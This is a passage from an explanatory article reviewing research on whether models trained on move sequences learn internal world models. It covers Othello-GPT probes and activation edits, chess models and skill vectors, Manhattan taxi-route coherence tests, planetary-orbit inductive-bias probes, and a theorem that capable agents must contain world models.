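Two moves are enough to show the difficulty. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The middle of the board now looks like this, with Black to move:

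| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | white | legal |
| **D** | | black | white | legal | |
| **E** | legal | white | black | | |
| **F** | | legal | | | |

D6 is legal only because D5 is white. If D5 were black, B7 and F3 would be legal instead, because Black could then trap C6 or E4 against D5. The color of D5 therefore decides whether Black may play on three squares, yet D5 has changed color twice without appearing in the list of moves. Later in a game, a line of trapped discs can stretch almost from one edge to the other, and the color of each disc depends on every capture that has reached it, so no fixed set of recent moves is enough to work out what is legal.

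Solving this problem greatly reduces a model's training loss. A model that tracked only which squares were empty would have to spread its prediction evenly over 58 of them, for a loss of log₂ 58 ≈ 5.9 bits. If the four legal moves are equally likely, a model that identifies them has a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The difference is almost 4 bits on a single move, compared with 0.08 bits for reading the boost button in the kickoff example.

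### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. A two-layer probe, which can compute more complicated functions, misclassified only 1.7%. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the low error rate depends on what Othello-GPT learned.

They then tested whether the model uses this information. In each of 1,000 positions, they picked one square and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different color, without changing the list of moves. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers because later layers also use activations that the edit hasn't changed. If the model uses the board information, its N most likely predictions should now match the N legal moves on the edited board. In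 the position above, changing D5 to black should remove D6 from the predictions and add B7 and F3.

The unedited model averaged 2.68 errors in predicting the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No transcript leads to these boards, so the model cannot have memorized the right moves for them.

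*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells Li's analogy of a crow that overhears Othello. Two friends play by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can hear them but not see the board, starts calling out legal moves of its own. The friends find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out in the current position. When they move a few seeds, the crow next calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This makes it hard to maintain that the crow merely repeats familiar sequences of sounds.

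Li and colleagues also tested which squares mattered for a prediction. They changed the model's internal representation of each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some of the players' strategy.

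### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes suggested that Othello-GPT stores the board in some tangled form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been looking for the wrong thing. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white:

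| Method | Squares correct, best layer |
|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the gap. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's color is then the product m·t, where +1 means black. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of activations, so it can't multiply m by t to recover the color, even if each can be read directly from the activations. Coding the discs as "mine" and "yours" also simplifies the network's task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

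This made editing much simpler. Each state of each square corresponds to a direction p in the network's activations x, so the researchers could change the state by adding a multiple of that direction, x′ = x + αp. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's color this way, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found directions that represent which discs the last move had flipped.

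The result carries over to models that learn several games at once. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of Othello variants, some with different rules for flipping discs. Linear probes could recover the board state in every variant, and performance at predicting moves dropped by only about half a percent.

### Whether a probe can find too much

Doubts about probes apply to Othello-GPT too. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. The network could hold a record of the moves without having worked out any captures. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the skeptic's view with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. An expert could find jet streams in its output, but one wouldn't say the model understands them.

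*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the worry about Othello was partly justified. It compares the probes with a simple guess, the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed color, which anyone can work out from the move list by noting who played where. The published scores imply that this guess gets about 80% of squares right. A linear black-or-white probe gets only 74.5%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks captures. In this replication, a nonlinear black-or-white probe reached 89%, which closes just under half of the gap between the guess and a perfect score. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap. The case for an internal board is therefore much stronger when discs are coded as "mine" or "yours" than when they are coded as black or white.

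Conclusions are harder to draw when the main evidence comes from probes, as in a study of poker. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair or two pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe with about 98%. But the type of hand follows directly from the cards, and the information was clearest in the early layers, close to the input, so the two-layer probe may have done much of the classification itself.

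Kamel and colleagues also hid the other players' cards and trained a probe to estimate the player's equity, roughly the chance of winning the hand. The probe's estimates correlated with values from simulations at 0.59, accounting for about a third of the variation. It would make sense for the model to learn equity, because the simulated players based their bets on it. An edit that raised the model's estimate and made it bet accordingly would be more convincing than the correlation.

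Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrust probes for similar reasons, so they compared models' internal representations with each other. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Li and colleagues' games. After training on the full set of random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the rate was between 34% and 77%, and models pretrained on ordinary text usually did worse than the others. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The representations matched closely, and the researchers report up to 99% accuracy at identifying positions on the board without labeled examples.

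They consider this stronger evidence than the probes, but it suggests only that the models learn which squares are near each other. The models could learn this because neighboring squares appear in similar places in the transcripts, without knowing the color of any disc. The edits remain the better evidence that the models track the current position.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked each model for two moves at a time. The error rate rose to between 3% and 6%, even with the full set of random games. If the second move were as easy as the first, the error rate should have stayed below about 0.2%. They blame a lack of longer-term planning, but a random legal move requires no planning, so the cause is unclear.

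### One board or many local rules

Even if Othello-GPT uses what the probes find, it may not have learned the game. It might instead rely on many separate rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board.

There is good evidence that it has such rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity using a decision tree with at most four questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal. Singh and colleagues also describe a neuron from earlier work that helps to update the board. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. As described,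 this rule doesn't check who owned those discs before, so it is a guess about what the move captured.

To check that the neurons do what their trees describe, the team switched off all those that respond to one pattern, such as a certain diagonal. They compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. On squares away from the center, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions in the first group and 0.76% in the second. The neurons clearly matter for their own patterns, but the move kept a fair part of its probability in most positions, so the network must have other ways to predict it.

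Legality in Othello is itself local, so local rules don't necessarily indicate poor understanding. A move can be legal in only 960 ways, counting every combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs, and a layer with 2,048 neurons has room for all of them. A complete set of such rules would give the right answer in every position, as long as they were applied to the correct board.

The edits suggest that the model's many rules read from one shared board. If each rule had its own record of the squares it needs, changing a disc would require edits in many places. Instead, adding a single direction for a single square, in several layers, makes nearly all the predictions correct for the changed board. The rules that update the board are more likely to cause errors than the rules that read it, since a mistake about a capture could affect many later moves.

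Near the end of a game, the model also seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the correct board first appears with the layer where the correct legal moves do. From about move 30 on, the legal moves sometimes appear first, and this happens more often as the board fills up. By then, a larger share of the empty squares is legal, so simpler clues may be enough. But the model still uses its internal board, since edits to it after move 30 cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

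These shortcuts may do some harm. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate does not reflect this because it counts only the model's top choice. If the model sampled its moves from these probabilities, it would break the rules noticeably more often toward the end. Nanda and colleagues also found that probes read the board less accurately late in the game, but they could not tell whether the model has trouble computing the board by then or just needs it less.

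### Chess and the skill of the players

The clearest results for Othello come from randomly generated games, not games people played. In Li and colleagues' model trained on championship games, even the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship dataset was too small. He downloaded 16 million human chess games from the site Lichess and trained two transformers, the larger with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character of written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

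The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored about 70% against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300, with draws counted as half a win. All 100 of its sampled games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

A linear probe that classified each square as empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. To test whether the model uses this representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low before the edit mostly because the model kept moving that piece. This is good evidence that the model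 uses the representation, but the edit was less precise than those in Othello. In Karvonen's example, deleting one pawn also made the model's record of the other pawns less clear.

Human games contain something that random games don't, namely players of different strength. The text that the model reads doesn't include their ratings, but estimating them helps to predict their moves. If k stands for the type of player, the best prediction of the next move a after the history h, which leads to position s, is

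p(a|h) = Σₖ p(k|h) · π(a|s, k)

The first factor is how likely the current player is to be of type k, and the second is what players of that type do in this position.

Suppose that half the players are strong and half are weak, and that in difficult positions strong players find the best move 90% of the time and weak players 30%. A model that can't distinguish them gives the best move a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.97 bits. Distinguishing them reduces the average loss to 0.68 bits. The model can largely infer the type of player from earlier moves. Each time a player finds the best move in a difficult position, the odds that the player is strong triple, so three such moves raise the odds from even to 27 to 1.

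Karvonen's model does seem to make such an estimate. From its activations between turns 25 and 35, a linear probe could tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. To test whether the estimate affects play, he averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. The difference between the two averages is a "skill vector", which he added to the model's activations or subtracted from them while it played Stockfish:

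| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen chose edits that left more than 98% of the model's moves legal, so the model still followed the rules almost all the time but played worse. This matters when reading the last column, because almost any damage to a network would make it lose more games.

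The 2.6-fold gain in the second row is the most interesting result. After 20 random moves, a game looks as if terrible players produced it, and the skill probe put 99.4% of such games in the weak group. The model then presumably predicts that the bad play will continue. Adding the skill vector counteracts this and recovers a good part of the model's ability. So at least some of the weak play came from the model's estimate of the players' skill, and it was capable of better moves than the ones it made. From the normal starting position, the gain was less than three percentage points, so the vector doesn't make the model 2.6 times better at chess in general.

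Karvonen says the gain was small because the players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, above the model's own level, so the model was already playing about as well as it could in a normal game. Other researchers have since trained chess models only on players below a fixed rating to test whether a model can outplay everyone it learned from.

### Getting the whole board right

If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.6% per square would mean that only about 77% of chessboards (0.996⁶⁴) had all 64 squares correct. The true share could be higher, because errors may cluster in the same positions, but even one misplaced piece can make a move illegal.

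Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, built a benchmark in which a model reads the moves of a game and must output the full position after each one. It does this with 75 labels, which cover all 64 squares as well as details such as castling rights and move counters. If one label is wrong, the whole position counts as wrong. Because the model is trained to output the board, a good score doesn't mean that it learned something beyond its labels. The question is whether it learned the rules for updating a position or only which positions are common in human games.

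All the models learned from 10 million human games, and Walker and Lyons tested them on both new human games and games of random legal moves. The rules are identical, but random play soon leads to positions that no sensible player would reach. They also cut random games to the lengths of human ones, so that longer games would not distort the comparison. The largest models, with about 35 to 43 million parameters, gave these results:

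| Test games | Positions entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random games, cut to human length | 96.60–99.03% |

These models have clearly learned most of the rules, since memorized positions would be of little use in random games. But they make errors dozens of times more often in random games than in human games. On full-length random games, which also run longer, the best model got only about 80% of positions right. The model that came second on the shortened games fell to 61% on the full ones, so a model can handle strange positions well and still make many errors over a long game.

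Small recurrent networks, which update a running summary after every move, did much better than transformers of the same size. On human games, the gap had almost disappeared by about 18 million parameters, but on random games it remained at every size.

A model can thus handle human games without fully learning the rules, because the positions that would expose its errors seldom come up. This could also help explain why the Othello model trained on championship games did worse than the one trained on random play, although the championship model also had far fewer games to learn from. A later test, which used different move sequences that lead to the same board, found a similar gap between Othello models trained on tournament games and those trained on random games.

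## Taxi routes and tournament Othello: correct next moves without a coherent map

A high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

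To detect models that predict correct next moves without a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues look more than one move ahead. They treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with rules that fix where each move leads. They then test whether a model trained only on sequences of moves tracks those states.

### Two tests on a small street grid

Imagine a town with eight intersections, joined by two-way streets, with north at the top:

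| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The compression test checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. For example, a taxi can get from point 5 to point 2 by driving north and then east, or east and then north. Its options from there are the same either way, so the model should accept the same continuations after either route. If it accepts "east, east" after one and rejects it after the other, it fails the test.

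The distinction test uses routes that lead to different places, such as 2 and 3. A taxi can go west, east or south from both, so a model that confuses them will still predict a legal next turn. The difference appears one turn later. "East, east" is legal from 2 but runs off the map from 3, and "west, west" is legal only from 3. A model passes if it accepts such a continuation after the right route and rejects it after the wrong one. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states have a continuation that separates them, though it may be long.

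A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of continuations legal from only one of two states that the model also accepts from only one. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts from only one state that really are legal from only one. In the compression test, no continuation should separate the two routes, so a pair scores zero if the model accepts any continuation after one route but not the other.

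### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The city's records contain only where each ride began and ended, so the researchers had to supply the routes. The first dataset used the shortest paths. For the second, the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, then found the shortest paths again. The third used random walks through the streets.

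Each training example gives the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move, with a marker for the end of the ride. The models never receive the map or the names of the intersections along the way. They are GPT-2-style transformers, with 89 million parameters for the shortest-paths dataset and 1.5 billion for the other two.

All three models seem to know the city. Given a new origin and destination, they produced a valid route between 96% and 99% of the time, and the first model's route was the true shortest path in 97% of cases. The new tests gave a different picture:

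| Training routes | Number of routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because there were ten times as many noisy paths as shortest paths, and the model trained on them did no better.

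A model's recall falls when it gives a legal turn a probability below 1%, but training on shortest paths rewards a model for doing this when the turn leads away from the destination. Such a model's low recall therefore partly reflects the routes it was trained on, and might be low even with a perfect map.

The compression score of 0.50 for random walks may be less bad than it sounds. For each pair of routes, the researchers drew 30 complete continuations from the model and failed the pair if even one of them was unacceptable after the other route. If all continuations were equally likely to pass, a pass rate of 97.7% would give a score of 0.50, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. When the test covered only one turn ahead, this model scored 100%.

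The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the model's routes. They had the random-walk model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then fed the routes to an algorithm that uses real streets wherever it can and adds a street only when a route makes no sense without it. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes as often as the model erred. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

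### What detours do

In the most practical of the tests, Vafa and colleagues interfered with the driving. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn that it rated least likely. They always left a way to reach the destination within the limit of 100 moves. The share of rides that were still valid was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
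|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so the first two datasets have no examples of recovering from one. This is the problem Pomerleau foresaw with recordings of good drivers. Random walks are full of pointless turns, and the model trained on them had to keep track of its position after each one. The noisy-path and random-walk models have the same size and design, so the difference in routes is the most likely reason for the gap, although the random-walk model was also trained on three times as many examples.

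### A map in the model, and a driver who gets lost

An incoherent set of routes could mean that the model's map is wrong, or that the map is good but the model sometimes tracks its position incorrectly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internals to find out which.

For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that identified the taxi's current position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses this information, they edited its activations when the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the direction for a different intersection, also one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would be right from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without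 the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers added the direction for a random intersection instead.

The model represented the streets too, though less clearly. When the researchers put an intersection into the activations and gave the model a legal move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets. A linear probe predicted the next intersection correctly for 89% of legal moves. The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places.

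The model's weakness is that it has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into activations with 1,600 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Normally the signal for the taxi's true position is still the strongest. When it weakens, noise can make a different intersection more active, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same exits tend to be represented by similar directions. The model can then recover using its record of recent positions.

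The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map. The map rides had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with about nine in the training rides. Repeated detours also put the taxi in these unfamiliar situations.

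This also changes what the model's compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, but 94 pairs still failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes the same but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures seem to come more from the model getting lost later in the ride than from it failing to recognize the shared intersection.

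Finally, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that the map is usable and that poor tracking causes some of the failures. Poor tracking doesn't explain all of them, though, because 28% of the detour rides still failed.

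The models trained on shortest paths fared much worse under the same examination:

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection predicted correctly | Typical error when steering by the compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 26° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18° |

These two models have a usable compass and very little of a map. They can drive toward a destination along familiar routes, and a detour leaves them with a sense of direction but no good idea of the streets. The original verdict therefore holds for them, even though it was too harsh on the random-walk model. (An earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues did read the correct position in over 90% of examples from the shortest-path models, but it used a different method and averaged over rides, so busy intersections may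 have counted for more.)

Researchers have also tried to improve the map by changing what the model must predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds the task of predicting the model's own next internal state, and reports a compression score of 0.71 on the Manhattan rides. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that predicting several turns at once also improves compression but makes the model slightly worse at telling different states apart. When Beckmann and colleagues tested next-state prediction in a smaller random-walk model, the share of next intersections they could recover rose from 82% to 95%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The choice of routes had a far larger effect than the training objective.

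### Tournament games and random games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello-GPT models, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Here a detour replaces the model's move with a random legal one:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Games still legal, 1% detours | Games still legal, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
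| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random legal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The compression score of zero is weaker evidence against a coherent model of the board than it seems, because two openings can lead to the same board but attract different kinds of player. The best prediction of the next move then depends on the opening as well as the board. Karvonen's chess model, which estimates the players' skill from their earlier moves, would fail for the same reason. Recall is also a poor measure here, as it was for the shortest-path taxis, because an accurate model should give a legal move that no champion would make a probability below 1%.

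The detour results are much harder to explain away. After a detour, the model's top-ranked move only has to be legal. At a 1% detour rate, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45), and 34% of all games ended in an illegal move. So the model failed in roughly three-quarters of the games with a detour. The championship model can continue a championship game, but this ability doesn't carry over to ordinary legal positions.

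Expertise may not fully explain this, since the championship model also had about 180 times fewer games to learn from. A larger comparison in chess suggests that the quantity of data matters a great deal, and that training on random games does not always work better. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tested them against an adversary. The adversary plays White and chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

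In ordinary test games, the models trained on large datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against the standard model trained on 10 million random games, and in a little under 40% of games against a model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess.

Those games began with openings from each model's own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started the Lichess model from positions produced by random legal moves, the adversary did much better:

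| Start of the game | Games in which the Lichess model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| Opening from the training data | just under 40% |
| 20 random moves | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 86% |

They argue that the model had looked sound because it tends to steer the game back toward familiar positions. It also has an advantage whenever a test counts only its top choice. A good player has a few sensible moves, so a model of good players gives each of them a high probability and rarely ranks an illegal move first. A random player chooses evenly among perhaps 30 legal moves, so each has a probability of about 3%, and a small error is enough to put an illegal move first.

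Even after 60 random moves, though, the Lichess model broke the rules less often than the random-game model did from its own familiar openings. The advantage of random data in Othello and Manhattan therefore doesn't carry over to this test. In all three tests, however, a model trained on purposeful play looks much better in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones.

As with the taxi model, some of the chess models' errors seem to have occurred even though the correct state was available inside the network. In one attack, the adversary chose moves to cause errors in a probe that read the board from the Lichess model's last layer. In 81% of the cases where the model made an illegal move, the board read by the probe ruled that move out.

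### Orbits without gravity

A model with a good internal map might still be unable to use it for anything but the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this by giving a trained model very few examples of a new task whose correct answers depend only on the state of the world. A model that organizes its inputs by state should generalize well from them. They call the method an inductive-bias probe, since a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. The method trains the whole model further and examines its answers, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged and examines its activations.

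Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Kepler could also predict orbits by fitting ellipses, but Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. They wanted to know whether the model had learned anything like Newton's laws.

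The researchers continued its training on the force that the sun exerts on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. With the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarize its answers. The formula was different for every sample of systems:

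| Sample | Formula that best fit the model's answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer couldn't infer it from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits do reflect both masses, and again got a nonsensical law. The missing mass may therefore explain some of the failure, but probably not all of it.

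*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the positions were written. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training it had no information that neighboring bins are close together. Even after 20 billion words of training, a linear readout of the coordinates from the model's word representations had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The model therefore lacked a good measure of distance, which made it hard to compute a force that depends on distance.

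Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its inputs during training, so that small errors would not accumulate. What it learned then depended on how much of the past it could use:

| Past positions available | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the model represents the shape of the whole orbit, as Kepler did, but with only two positions it can't fit an ellipse reliably and represents the force instead, as Newton did. The long history also gives better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a model only to predict positions therefore doesn't favor Newton's account, and the researchers had to take away useful information to get it.

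This reply doesn't fully answer the original result. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the central body always has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. They also read the force with a linear probe, which doesn't show that the model would apply it to a new task.

### The same boards under the new test

The inductive-bias probe gave a poor result for Othello too. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and trained the model on 100 examples at a time. If m(x) is the model's answer after the moves x, and φ(x) is the board those moves lead to, the two scores are

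R = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. R measures whether different routes to the same board get the same answer, and D whether different boards get different answers. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. An identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped it to treat boards as units.

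These results are compatible with the linear probes that read the board from Othello-GPT. A network can represent both the current board and the moves that led to it. When it then learns arbitrary labels from 100 examples, it may rely on either, and any reliance on the moves will lower R. The low score shows that the network doesn't use the board by default in a new task, though it may still represent it.

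Vafa and colleagues also found that the models tend to use the set of legal next moves instead of the full board. The models were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if both allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is expected from training on next moves, which penalizes a mistake about a disc only when it affects a prediction. Beckmann and colleagues found that a model similarly grouped Manhattan intersections by their exits, but it could also tell the intersections in each group apart.

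### When an agent must have a model of the world

These experiments show what particular models learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about what an agent must have learned if it is good enough at reaching goals.

The agent chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state fully. The environment's rules don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

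The agent also has a failure rate δ, measured against the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it with probability at least 0.6. This must hold for every goal up to depth n. The theorem then guarantees that someone who can only query the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, with an error of at most

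|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, some values of this bound are:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best agent must still have an accurate model if it can manage long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because the allowed error can be larger than the probability of the event. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound on the model's error is 0.02 even for a perfect agent at goal depth 51, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

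In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose that a car's boost button works 70% of the time and the agent will press it ten times. Its goal is to make one of two statements come true, "the boost works at most r times" or "the boost works more than r times", and its first action commits it to one of them. For r = 6, the second statement has a probability of 0.65, so a good agent chooses it. For r = 7, the first has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. It switches at the median number of successes, which here is seven out of ten, giving an estimate of 0.7. More presses give a finer estimate.

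An imperfect agent may switch bets in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits this error to places where the two bets are close. At r = 6, the worse bet succeeds with probability 0.35, or 54% as often as the better one, so an agent with a failure rate below 46% can't choose it.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals, because such an agent never has to know how likely any outcome is. If it wants the car to be moving at the next step, it only needs to know that boosting is more likely to achieve this than holding back. It would boost whether the button worked 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that don't narrow the possible range of any transition probability.

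*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that don't observe everything and to agents that choose at random. Random choice makes the estimate less accurate and requires a failure rate below one half, but it doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment.

### What the theorem implies for copied behavior

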